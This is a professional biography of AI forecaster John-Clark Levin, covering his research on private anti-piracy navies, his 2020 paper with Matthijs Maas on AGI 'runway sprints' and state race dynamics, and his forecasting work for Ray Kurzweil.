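# John-Clark Levin: a professional biography of the AI forecaster and head of research for Ray Kurzweil

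## Education and first research on private navies, 2010 to 2015

John-Clark Levin is an American researcher who forecasts when advanced artificial intelligence will arrive and what effects it will have. He leads research for the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil and advises Greenmantle, the historian Niall Ferguson's consultancy. According to *John-Clark Levin*, a biographical note from the Yorktown Institute, a policy institute where he is a fellow, his research fed into Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, and he regularly advises governments and large companies. He first specialized in the armed private ships that guarded merchant vessels against Somali pirates.

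Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI at least as capable as humans in every cognitive domain, the definition Levin and Matthijs Maas used in a 2020 paper. Superintelligence means AI that greatly surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task. Levin works in foresight, the systematic study of what may happen, when, and what signs would come first. A foresight study of AGI would therefore offer a date and some account of the developments to expect before it.

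### Claremont and Harvard

In the summer of 2010 Levin was about to begin his third year at Claremont McKenna College in California, where he was majoring in linguistics and in philosophy, politics and economics. He had already edited the *Claremont Independent*, a student journal of conservative and libertarian thought, and was interning at the *Wall Street Journal*. Claremont McKenna College's *Opinion Piece by John-Clark Levin '12 Gets Byline in Wall Street Journal* summarises his first article for the newspaper, in which he judged the 1985 Live Aid concerts a failure. The concerts raised $283 million for famine relief in Ethiopia, but newly available documents suggested that much of the money had paid for arms. Levin concluded that charity could not end famine while corruption and instability lasted. He would later trace Somali piracy to ineffective government as well.

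Levin began studying piracy through a student fellowship. In 2010 the Keck Center for International and Strategic Studies awarded him its Arthur R. Adams Fellowship, which he used to research private maritime security, according to the author note in Barnes & Noble's listing of *Private Anti-Piracy Navies*. A paper on private anti-piracy forces off the Horn of Africa followed in 2011. Levin then expanded the subject into a book with one of his teachers, John J. Pitney Jr., a professor of government at Claremont McKenna. Lexington Books published it in late 2013, after Levin, a member of the class of 2012, had left the college.

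It is unclear whether Levin completed his degree at Harvard. According to the same author note, he was pursuing a degree in public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School, and a note under an article he published in September 2014 describes him as pursuing a graduate degree at Harvard. The Yorktown Institute lists Harvard among the places where he studied but names no qualification.

In *The Death of History*, an essay he wrote with Levin in July 2026, Ferguson recalls that the two met at Harvard 15 years earlier, when Ferguson was a professor there and Levin was an undergraduate interested in the future of AI. Levin was studying at Claremont McKenna College in California, where he was a junior in February 2011, according to the college. If Ferguson's recollection is accurate, Levin was probably visiting Harvard, though neither man explains why.

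### Why shipowners hired private warships

Pitney and Levin's *Private Anti-Piracy Navies* begins with a change in how pirates made money. Pirates had worked off the Horn of Africa, on and off, for at least 2,000 years. Levin (2014) explained in *Maritime Mercenaries or Innovative Defense?* that pirates elsewhere boarded ships and stole valuables. Each attack cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars at most, which shipping companies could write off. The Somali pirates who drew the world's attention in 2008 seized whole ships, even supertankers, and held them for ransom in ports controlled by warlords. This raised the damage from one attack to millions or tens of millions of dollars.

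Conditions on land made this possible. In a lecture at the University of California, Los Angeles, Levin said that the Somali government had no authority over the country's ports and that individuals invested in pirate expeditions for a share of the proceeds (Kirt, 2015, *Private maritime security*).

According to Levin, private protection sometimes cost six figures for a single transit. The new kind of attack created a market for it because the potential losses were much larger. If an escort cost $100,000, it would pay for itself by removing a 1 in 100 risk of a hijacking that would cost $10 million, whereas it would pay for itself against a $100,000 theft only if an attack were otherwise certain.

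Some shipowners first tried sending their vessels many hundreds of miles out of the way. Others ran their ships faster, which made boarding harder but burned a great deal of fuel. Naval patrols could not cover so large an area, and the pirates kept extending their range. That left armed private security, either as guards aboard merchant ships or as separate escort vessels sailing alongside them. Companies bought surplus boats and converted them into escorts. Levin told his Los Angeles audience that these were the first non-national vessels dedicated to fighting in more than 200 years. The book's main precedent, the British East India Company's private navy, is older still and fought pirates in the same waters.

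Levin argues against leaving the protection of merchant shipping to state navies because it takes warships away from other missions. The United States could send overwhelming force, but a destroyer on pirate patrol is unavailable for missile defence or delivering humanitarian aid. Most navies also lack ships small enough for the work. A modern warship carries expensive equipment for shooting down missiles and sinking submarines, which helps little against a few armed men in a skiff. A converted surplus boat does the narrower job without that expense.

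Levin wrote in 2014 that pirates aborted most attacks on privately protected ships and had never hijacked one. As more owners paid for protection, pirates struggled to find unguarded targets, and naval task forces could spend more time hunting pirates. Claremont McKenna College's *Arming Captain Phillips* reports that Levin wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2013 that attacks had fallen from 237 to 75 since 2011, when several major maritime nations began to let merchant ships carry armed private guards.

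The drop of about two thirds is weaker evidence for the book's thesis than it looks, because naval patrols, longer routes and higher speeds were all in use over the same period, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. Levin was not always careful about this. The Daily Signal quoted him as saying at a Heritage Foundation event that piracy plummeted "as a result" of the new measures, whereas the publisher's description of the book attributes the decline only partly to private security. The decline also followed a change in the rules on guards aboard merchant ships, so it provides little evidence about the separate escort vessels that give the book its title.

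### The law of private force at sea

Pitney and Levin devote a chapter to legal and regulatory problems, and Levin often discussed them in talks and interviews. At first most major nations applied the same strict law of self-defence at sea as on land. Private guards act only in defence and answer to no military command, so the main legal question is when defence may begin. Levin gave the example of pirates who climb onto a merchant ship without firing at it. By his account, an escort crew may not lawfully attack them at that stage, even though a hijacking may be minutes away.

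Jurisdiction is the larger difficulty. In a 2014 interview titled *Private Anti-Piracy Navies*, Emil Maine asked Levin how it affects security companies. Levin answered that after any pirate attack, the ship's flag state, the shipowner's country and the crew's home countries can all claim jurisdiction over the suspects. A private escort adds another flag and another owner. In practice, he said, states have mostly tried to avoid prosecuting pirates, because one country pays to try and imprison them, possibly for decades, while every trading nation benefits.

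The same legal conflicts can affect the guards themselves. Levin imagined an escort crew that mistakes fishermen for attackers and shoots them. The flag states of the escort and the merchant ship might each apply their own law of self-defence and disagree about whether the crew had committed a crime. International standards for security companies and widely accepted rules on the use of force existed by then, but neither were binding, and domestic law took precedence. Very few cases had tested the question.

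A reader of the interview objected that such a shooting would most likely happen in a coastal state's territorial waters, or in the wider zone where that state holds economic rights, and that the coastal state would take up the case. He cited India's accusation that two Italian marines had killed fishermen, a dispute still unresolved after two years, and added that private guards have no power to arrest anyone. Maine replied that a short interview could not cover everything and referred him to the book, which the reader admitted he had not read. Levin did not join the exchange. The objection is a fair correction to the example, but it strengthens Levin's general point by adding another state with a claim.

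West African governments barred armed foreign guards from their territorial waters, so a merchant ship had to stop at the twelve-mile limit and either transfer its guards to another vessel or get rid of their weapons. Owners often then hired local paramilitary groups for the last stretch. Levin thought this was much worse than using the foreign guards, because it moved security from internationally accountable companies to unregulated groups. He believed the practice survived because it enriched corrupt officials. Private escort crews also risked arrest. In 2013, Indian authorities arrested the crew of the escort ship *Seaman Guard Ohio* and detained them for a long period.

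### Predictions and reception

The book closes with an assessment of where private navies were heading. According to the publisher's description, the fall in Somali piracy had led to overconfidence, and governments short of money might withdraw their warships too early and let the pirates return. Over the next two years, Levin also predicted that security companies would follow piracy to the Gulf of Guinea and the Strait of Malacca, where hijackers were pumping oil out of tankers to sell on the black market. He counted 14 such hijackings in the Strait of Malacca since 2011. He argued that navies would not respond there as they had off Somalia, because they had to stay within reach of possible crises in places such as the Black Sea and the South China Sea.

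In Los Angeles in January 2015, Levin said that terrorists would probably attack ships "in the next few years", as al-Qaida had done when it bombed the American destroyer USS *Cole* in 2000, and that this would increase demand for escorts. In the long run, he predicted, countries would cut back their navies because they could hire private forces in a crisis. He was thinking of smaller states such as Denmark and the Netherlands, which might no longer be able to justify the most expensive warships. Levin gave reasons for these forecasts, but he set loose time limits or none and gave no numerical probabilities, so they are hard to score.

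Reviews of the book were mostly favorable. In *John J. Pitney and John-Clark Levin, Private anti-piracy navies*, Hebert (2015) called it "exceptionally well written and researched" and thought that scholars who study market processes would find research ideas in it. The review appeared in *The Review of Austrian Economics*, which publishes work on what markets can provide without the state, and compared the book with economic writing on private law and protection, including David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*. Hebert also complained that Pitney and Levin cite conversations and emails with Eugene Kontorovich, a legal scholar who has written on the difficulty of prosecuting pirates, because readers cannot consult them.

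A reviewer in *The Bridge* praised the research and recommended the book as an introduction, but had a more basic doubt. The reviewer found it difficult to imagine how a private navy could be viable in the Gulf of Guinea or the Strait of Malacca, where Levin expected the industry to grow. Levin did not reply to the review directly, though his 2014 article deals with the same problem. He conceded that Nigeria and Indonesia disliked what they saw as foreign mercenaries, and that companies would have to cultivate good relations with governments in the region. He still expected the business to continue, because owners would pay for any protection that cost less than piracy, and because a perfect record would win over sceptical regulators. Levin explains well why shipowners would want escorts, but he is less convincing on why a hostile government would admit them, and the reviewer's case is stronger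 on that point.

On 10 December 2015, Levin discussed the book at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, with Seth Cropsey as moderator. The Hudson Institute's *Private Anti-Piracy Navies* (2015), the notice for the event, describes Cropsey as a senior fellow and director of Hudson's Center for American Seapower. Its list of speakers instead identifies him as president of the Yorktown Institute, which is probably a later update. Levin's fellowship at Yorktown may be partly due to this connection, but there is no source for this.

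### From maritime security to AI

There is little evidence on how Levin came to AI, and the sources differ on when he began studying it. According to the Yorktown Institute's note, he has studied AI and its impacts for 16 years at Claremont, Harvard and Cambridge. Counting back from 2026 gives a start in about 2010, the year of his fellowship on maritime security. Singularity University, which lists him among its experts, describes him as having studied AI for "the past decade" at Harvard and Cambridge, and does not mention Claremont. Its note appears to date from about 2025, which would put the start nearer to 2015.

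Both figures could be true if the longer one counts his interest as an undergraduate and the shorter one counts more sustained work. Ferguson's memory of a student curious about AI in about 2011 supports the earlier date, but Levin co-wrote the essay in which it appears, so it is hardly independent evidence. The author notes printed with the book and with his 2014 article describe him as a writer on maritime security who was studying public policy, and do not mention AI. Most likely, he was interested in both subjects for several years but published only on maritime security during that time. When and why AI became his main subject is unknown.

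## Cambridge and the 2020 paper with Matthijs Maas

By 2020 Levin was studying AI as a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge. He presumably joined St John's College in 2016, the year printed after his name in *Superintelligent AI*, the college's notice for his online talk on 25 March 2026. He was doing a PhD in politics and international studies, according to the college's October 2017 page *St John's team to take on University Challenge*, and he listed the same department on his 2020 paper.

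According to the 2026 notice, he was still completing his doctorate, on foresight about AI, while working for Kurzweil, about ten years after he seems to have arrived at Cambridge. A full-time Cambridge PhD usually takes three or four years, and his outside work probably explains much of the difference. There is no sign that Cambridge has awarded the degree. The Yorktown Institute's note, still online in September 2026, lists Cambridge among the places where he has studied but does not mention a doctorate. The thesis title and supervisor's name do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether the 2020 paper is part of the thesis.

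Levin wrote that paper with Matthijs Maas, then at the Centre for International Law and Governance in the University of Copenhagen's law faculty. Maas already worked on arms control and had published a 2019 article on what the history of nuclear weapons implied for limits on military AI. According to CSER's *Matthijs Maas*, he later worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where he studied the governance of extreme technological risks. He is now a senior research fellow at LawAI, a research institute for law and AI. According to LawAI's *Dr Matthijs M. Maas*, he holds a doctorate in law from Copenhagen and wrote *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, which Oxford University Press published in 2025.

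### Surface area and the runway

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), Levin and Maas asked how anyone could tell when AGI had come within reach of an effort like the Manhattan Project. They wrote the paper for a workshop on evaluating progress in AI, held alongside that year's European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. They thanked Niall Ferguson, among others, for helpful conversations.

Levin and Maas start by arguing that more money can't always speed up a breakthrough. They think that if the US government had set out in 1932 to find military uses for nuclear physics, it would probably still not have had a working bomb by 1935, whether it spent 4% or 40% of GDP on the search. Physicists did not discover nuclear fission until 1938, and nobody in 1932 could have listed the necessary tasks, such as enriching uranium or designing the explosive lenses that compress a bomb's core. By 1942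 scientists could list them, and the Manhattan Project took about three and a half years.

Levin and Maas use "surface area" to mean how far a problem can be split into parts that many people, with ample funding, can work on at once. A problem with a small surface area needs a series of theoretical breakthroughs, each dependent on the last, so hiring more scientists does little to speed up progress. When the surface area is large, teams can work on separate parts in parallel, and more money brings faster progress. Levin and Maas place AI on a scale that begins before Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, when nobody had yet formulated the problem, and ends at a hypothetical point where every scientific question has been answered and the only remaining work is to build the hardware or supply the data.

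The runway is the period in which AGI is understood well enough for a massive engineering effort to reach it within several years. A runway sprint is a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project that tries to build AGI before rivals do. As a loose guide, Levin and Maas suggest that a sprint would shorten work that would otherwise take more than ten years to about three and a half, as with the atomic bomb, or at most eight, as with the Apollo moon landings.

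At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4% of US GDP a year. Levin and Maas used that share, about $80 billion a year in 2020, as the scale of a sprint. The largest scientific projects cost far less. LIGO, the American observatory that detects gravitational waves, cost under $33 million a year during its development. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, cost about $475 million a year to build, and forecasts for ITER, an international fusion reactor in France, averaged just under $2 billion a year. A sprint would cost about 40 times as much per year as ITER and nearly 170 times as much as the collider.

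Levin and Maas concluded that a sprint would be "effectively beyond the means of the private sector" and that only a few of the richest states could attempt it. They thought those states would find the money if they saw a strategic need, since the United States already expected to spend about $16 billion a year on the F-35 fighter. By comparison, training GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model, had cost about $12 million in computing. A sprint also would not need a secret laboratory in the desert, because computing can take place at many sites and a government could quietly support private companies.

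### Where AI stood in 2020

Levin and Maas considered three possibilities. AI might still be approaching the runway, if ideas essential to human-level thought had yet to be discovered. It might already be on the runway, if systems like GPT-3 mainly needed more data, computing power and parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In that case AGI might arrive with GPT-5 or GPT-12. Or there might never be a runway, because a single cheap discovery would suddenly turn existing technology into AGI.

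They thought the field was most likely still approaching the runway, mainly because of how well-informed people were behaving. If AGI were within sprinting distance, they reasoned, somebody with money or good information would be acting on it. But almost no leading lab or researcher described AGI as fully understood in theory. No AI lab had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each spent over $10 billion a year on research and development and could have paid for more. There were also no credible rumours of a secret American or Chinese project.

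Their case for expecting a runway at all is weaker. They pointed out that the bomb, the moon landing, LIGO, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider all succeeded through large-scale engineering, and they saw no reason to expect AGI to differ. But they drew these examples from a list of large engineering projects, which would exclude any problem solved by a single inexpensive idea.

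States can also start a sprint too early. From 1983 to 1993, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year trying to build what Levin and Maas would call AGI, though it had a very primitive understanding of what that required. Levin and Maas argued that sprints would deserve attention even if nine out of ten were premature and only one succeeded.

### Six signals

Since nobody can measure surface area precisely, Levin and Maas proposed six signs that it is growing. The most basic is a roadmap of sub-problems that would add up to AGI once all were solved, which also requires a clearer idea of what AGI is. Another is a known production function, a formula for how much performance improves with more training time, data or computing power, which a state could use to divide its budget sensibly. A third is capital intensiveness, the extent to which progress depends on things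 that money can buy in almost any quantity, such as computer hardware. Discoveries are harder to buy, because hiring more researchers does not reliably produce proportionally more ideas.

Parallelism matters because every large project runs into obstacles. If there are several possible ways round a bottleneck, separate teams can try them at once, and one failure does not stop the whole effort. Feedback speed matters too, because if an AI system needed long training in the physical world, in real time, no budget could speed up that training. The remaining signal is the behaviour of key actors, such as a lab that suddenly seeks far more money or a government that starts putting opaque funding into private AI work.

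One of these signals was already partly visible. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, reported that language models' prediction errors fall in a regular way as parameters, data and computing power increase, which is a kind of production function. Levin and Maas cited this work when they described the possibility that AI was already on the runway, but they did not weigh it as a signal. It was incomplete evidence in any case, because a model's error rate in predicting text is a weak measure of its distance from AGI.

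### Why states might race

Before the runway, a sprint to AGI would be very expensive and would fail, so states give up little by cooperating on AI governance. Levin and Maas warned that this could create a false sense of security. Once a government believes it can sprint to AGI, it will realise that its rivals can too, and it may start at once even if unsure that the runway has arrived. They compared the situation to a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected.

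They gave no numbers, so the payoffs below are illustrative. The payoffs shown are for state A, and higher numbers are better. State B faces the same choices and payoffs.

| State A | State B | Ordinary race | Only a two-sided race is unsafe | Any sprint is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Holds back | Sprints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sprints | Holds back | 4 | 4 | 2 |
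| Sprints | Sprints | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the ordinary race, A does better by sprinting whether B holds back (4 instead of 3) or sprints (2 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both sprint and get 2, when they could both have had 3 by holding back.

Now suppose both states fear an unsafe AGI more than they fear losing. The result depends on what they think makes AGI unsafe. If the danger comes only from the haste of two competing projects, a joint sprint is worth 0 to each state, less than the 1 it gets for losing. Each state then prefers to hold back if its rival sprints, but still prefers to sprint if its rival holds back. The stable result is that only one state sprints, so each has a reason to commit to sprinting first.

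If any sprint is too dangerous, each state does better by holding back whatever its rival does (a payoff of 3 rather than 2, or 1 rather than 0), so neither sprints. This requires both states to share the fear, because a state that holds back will lose if its rival still has the payoffs of an ordinary race. Levin and Maas noted that rushing could compromise safety, but they did not consider whether fear of this would change what states want.

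Levin and Maas acknowledged that publishing a measure of the distance to AGI could start the race by showing every government when to begin, but they thought the benefits probably outweighed the risk. Shared metrics could work as a fire alarm that gives others time to take precautions, and they could help democracies judge whether an authoritarian rival had secretly begun a sprint. They wrote that asking openly was better than having governments "groping privately for answers".

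This is a good reply if governments are going to ask the question anyway, but Levin and Maas themselves reported little sign of that in 2020. If states have the payoffs of an ordinary race, an alarm that everybody trusts would make both sides sprint at once. It would help mainly if it sounded early enough for states to reach an agreement first, or if they already feared AGI enough to hold back.

### Private money since 2020

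The claim that a sprint would be beyond private means has not held up. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record, as the Associated Press (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The base offering of 980 million shares at $83 each comes to about $81 billion, roughly the annual budget that Levin and Maas had thought only a few states could afford.

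The comparison is inexact because a share offering happens once, while a sprint would need the money every year. US GDP has also grown, and 0.4% of it is now about $120 billion. Sales of AI chips are a better measure of continuing spending. Nvidia, the largest maker, had quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua (November 2026) in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. Data-centre customers therefore spent about $108 billion in one quarter, a rate of over $400 billion a year and more than three times the updated sprint budget. Many companies and some governments contribute to this total, and part of it pays for running existing models, so it does not amount to a single project. Even so, companies now invest in AI on a scale that Levin and Maas expected only from states.

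The historian Adam Tooze thinks AI's dangers are unprecedented because of this origin in private business. In Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI race is not a modern 'Manhattan Project'", 2026), he traces the technology to the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising. If he is right, Levin and Maas's historical models were misleading on this point, because governments ran both the Manhattan Project and Apollo from the start.

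The money also reverses their main evidence about timing. They had argued that investors would be paying far more for AGI if it were within sprinting distance, and investors now are. Labs have also found ways to use very large sums, which by the same reasoning implies that the surface area has grown. Levin and Maas allowed that investors can be wrong, but their reasoning has to apply to high investment as well as low.

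### Was AI already on the runway in 2020?

Much of what has happened since GPT-3 fits the possibility Levin and Maas thought less likely. Labs kept enlarging the same general kind of model, and its abilities kept growing. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too.

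AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts AI agents in unfamiliar interactive environments, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It did less well on some other tests, scoring 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. No generally accepted test for AGI exists, and neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition. The 2020 paper requires AGI to have at least human ability in every cognitive domain, and these results do not establish whether GPT-6 Astra meets that requirement.

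Labs made these systems larger, but they also used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train them to work through problems step by step. If that was a breakthrough nobody could have planned for in 2020, the field was still approaching the runway. But Levin and Maas had allowed for some theoretical work on the runway, as long as many well-paid computer scientists could confidently be expected to finish it. The newer training methods look more like that kind of work, since several competing labs had similar ones within months of each other.

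The runway had probably begun by about 2020, earlier than Levin and Maas thought. This is uncertain because no government tried a sprint then, and one that did might have backed the wrong approach or run short of chips. If so, the signal they relied on most, the behaviour of key actors, was misleading when it mattered, because investors and governments had not yet seen the opportunity. The production function would have given an earlier warning. Levin and Maas also expected that if a runway already existed, states had either missed it or secretly begun to sprint. They did not discuss companies going down it in public with their own money.

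### Calls for an AGI Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises the US Congress, proposed something very close to a runway sprint. The first of ten key recommendations in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted AI supplies to have the Pentagon's "DX" rating, which moves a project's orders ahead of others. All 12 members approved the report. The recommendation did not name a sum.

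This was the kind of sprint through private companies that Levin and Maas had considered possible, except that the commission proposed it openly. The commission also set a higher target than theirs. It defined AGI as AI that matches humans in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second part of this definition is close to what Levin and Maas call superintelligence.

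The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the AI-risk think tank the Future of Life Institute, objected the next day. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024) he called the proposal a "suicide race". He argued that AI that was better than humans at all thinking would also be better at AI research, and could therefore improve itself very quickly. Nobody knows how to control such a system, and a race would leave no time to find out. He wanted the United States to build "Tool AI" for industry, medicine and defence instead.

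In the table's terms, he believes that any sprint is unsafe. He calls an uncontrollable AI the almost inevitable result, which is a stronger claim than he needs, since even a modest chance of one could make a sprint too risky. But his argument can only restrain governments that accept it, and the commission was more worried about losing to China. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners, found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China and little interest in Washington in regulating AI.

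Levin and Maas expected a government's view to change suddenly once it recognised the runway. In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner also predicts a government project, but he expects a consensus on AGI to form gradually, as it did with the atomic bomb. He writes that officials ignored the physicist Leo Szilard's early warnings about the bomb and acted once most scientists had come to believe in it.

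So far Washington has used the Manhattan Project's name more than it has adopted the project's aim. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to Gibbons (2026) in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, a critique of nuclear analogies in AI policy. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which combines AI with the national laboratories' supercomputers and research facilities. Officials compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, according to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), a Chinese account of the programme. The mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years.

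By July 2026 federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to Genesis for 278 projects, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. Huxiu reports that universities lead 168 of these and companies only 19. Later awards brought the first-year total to 297, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The "super intelligence" in that title refers to AI for scientific research. Some of the money may not be new. Darío Gil, who runs the programme, has denied reports that his office is diverting research funds to it, as Zhang (2026) describes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

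Genesis uses AI to speed up science and does not aim to reach AGI before China, so it is not a runway sprint. It is also too small, because even if the government spent the whole $5 billion in one year, that would be a sixteenth of the budget in the 2020 paper. A real sprint could still follow. In October 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the likely start in November 2027, in response to the question *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (Anthony, 2020). On a separate question, they gave only an 11% chance that the group that builds the first AGI would be part of a government project.

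The prisoner's dilemma has therefore not yet played out between governments as Levin and Maas feared, at least in public. The most likely reason is that American companies were already racing, which left the US government less to gain from a project of its own. Neither Levin nor Maas appears to have commented publicly on how the paper's predictions have turned out.

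## Research for Ray Kurzweil and advisory work

Levin and Maas proposed signs that AGI was coming within reach, and Ray Kurzweil, for whom Levin now works, has predicted the year it will arrive. Kurzweil became known in the 1970s and 1980s for machines that recognize characters and patterns. According to The New Republic's *The Prophet*, this work produced the flatbed scanner and the first reading machine for the blind, and Kurzweil then built a synthesizer at Stevie Wonder's request. He started tracking the price of computing to time the release of his inventions, and later used the same data to forecast AI.

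### Kurzweil's two dates

Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that AI would reach human level, or AGI, by 2029. In Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he defined AGI as a computer that can do anything a human can do. He also expects AI to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges exchanging text messages with it cannot tell it from a person. He has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that it will, under rules he considers much harder than the usual ones.

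Kurzweil also predicts what he calls the singularity for 2045. By then he expects people to have merged with AI and expanded their intelligence a millionfold by connecting their brains directly to computers in the cloud. LifeArchitect's *Ray Kurzweil* reproduces an October 2024 interview in which Peter Diamandis asked why this should take until 2045 if AI reaches human level in 2029 and keeps doubling in power. Kurzweil answered that machines smarter than people would not amount to a singularity until people could think with them directly. His 2045 date therefore depends on progress in connecting brains to computers as well as in AI.

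### Levin's part in the work

It is unclear when Levin began working for Kurzweil. He must have started before June 2024, when *The Singularity Is Nearer* came out, and may have started years earlier, since Kurzweil was writing early drafts of the book before May 2022.

The best evidence of Levin's work for Kurzweil is in the acknowledgements of *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Kurzweil thanks him for "meticulous research and intelligent analysis of the data" and calls that data a basic foundation of the book. He thanks Levin right after his family and before his editor and agent. Kurzweil also lists Levin among 16 members of a team that helped with research, writing and logistics, but does not say which chapters or figures Levin worked on.

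The forecasts are Kurzweil's. He published the 2029 date in 1999 and the 2045 date in 2005, before Levin started college. Levin helped assemble the evidence for Kurzweil's existing case, but his work on the book does not show that he agrees with all of it. For example, Kurzweil predicts that by the early 2030s medical progress will add a year to people's life expectancy for every year they live. As far as is known, Levin has not publicly adopted that forecast.

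Levin now heads research at Kurzweil Technologies. According to the Yorktown Institute, he leads work on timelines and roadmaps to AGI and on metrology, the science of measurement. Metrology is close to the subject of the 2020 paper. He also studies ways to keep broadly superhuman systems safe and under human control, and follows the use of AI in biomedicine, materials science and humanoid robotics. Neither he nor the company appears to have published a roadmap or timeline under his name, so outsiders cannot check most of this work.

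### What a doubling time can predict

One piece of Levin's forecasting appears publicly in a footnote to Ferguson (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a working paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution. Ferguson looks for an AI equivalent of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He suggests that the price-performance of computing hardware, the amount of computation that a fixed sum buys, might double every 12 to 16 months, and thanks Levin for the formulation.

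The gain over any period is 2 raised to the number of doublings. Over five years (60 months), doubling every 12 months gives five doublings and a 32-fold gain (2⁵), while doubling every 16 months gives 3.75 doublings and a gain of about 13-fold (2^3.75).

| Doubling time | Gain in 5 years | Gain in 10 years | Cost after 5 years of a $1 million computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 32-fold | 1,024-fold | $31,000 |
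| 16 months | 13-fold | 181-fold | $74,000 |
| 24 months, as in Moore's law | 6-fold | 32-fold | $177,000 |

Levin's range matches two figures that Kurzweil uses. The book gives a doubling time of about 16 months, and Kurzweil told Science Friday that the cloud gets twice as fast every year for the same money. Both are faster than the long-run average of about one doubling every 18 months. Kurzweil says that, after inflation, a dollar now buys 75 quadrillion times as much computation as it did in 1939, which works out to about 56 doublings in 84 years.

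Forecasting a date for AGI from this trend also requires an estimate of how much computation AGI needs. Kurzweil said in the same interview that he had estimated about a trillion calculations per second and had got 2029 from his graph of calculations per second per dollar. The latest hardware he cited performed 135 billion calculations per second per dollar. Reaching a trillion takes another 2.9 doublings, or three to four years at Levin's rates, which is roughly consistent with 2029.

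AGI could run on hardware that costs more than a dollar. By Kurzweil's figures, $10 of hardware already exceeded a trillion calculations per second in 2024, and a laboratory could have exceeded that speed in about 2000 with $1 million of hardware. No computer of that time came close to human ability, so either a trillion calculations per second is far too low a requirement or the computers lacked the right software. We can't tell which from hardware prices alone. An error in the requirement also matters more than an error in the doubling time. If AGI needs a thousand times more computation than expected, it will arrive 10 to 13 years later on the same trend.

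A doubling time is more useful for predicting when researchers will be able to afford a system that they already know how to build, if they also know how much computation it needs. This is why the 2020 paper treated a known production function as a sign that AGI was approaching. Kurzweil may well be right about 2029, but the price of hardware would be only a small part of the reason.

### Can the trend continue?

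Kurzweil argues that exponential growth in computing has already continued several times after a particular kind of hardware reached its limits. Engineers moved from electromechanical relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and integrated circuits, and price-performance kept rising through wars and recessions. This is his reply to the usual objection to such forecasts, that exponential growth stops when something it depends on runs out. He attributes the trend to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, in which each generation of computers makes the next easier to design. He expects something else to replace transistors when they reach their physical limits, and thinks the ultimate limits of computation are very far away.

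This is a good answer for the next five years, because a trend that has lasted more than eight decades probably has some time left. It is a weaker answer to another objection, that cheaper hardware may not be enough. Ferguson lists nine constraints on AI that would apply even if Levin's doubling continued. They include the supply of training data, the number of advanced chip factories and the few hundred elite engineers and data scientists. He also doubts whether capital markets can finance up to $9 trillion of spending in five years, and counts public hostility to data centres as a constraint.

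Electricity is also on the list. In 2024 Kurzweil said that solar and wind power were doubling every four years and could meet all energy needs within about ten. At a conference in Barcelona in March 2025, the moderator pointed out that AI's demand for power was outpacing supply. Kurzweil answered that more efficient models would solve the problem over the next few years. Power was still scarce enough to limit the American AI industry when Ferguson wrote in June 2026.

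### Levin's own forecast

In the essay he wrote with Ferguson in July 2026, Levin gave his own date for when AI would match the general intelligence of humans, "likely around the end of this decade". They mentioned it while explaining why tests that tell people from bots will stop working, and gave no probability or argument for it.

Levin's forecast is very close to Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI, and there is no way to tell whether Levin reached it independently. The view is also no longer unusual. Kurzweil cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts expected human-level AI in about 2060, but forecasters on Metaculus moved from the 2040s or 2050s to 2029 by May 2022, and later to dates as early as 2026. Agreeing with Kurzweil would have been better evidence of foresight in 1999, when far fewer people did.

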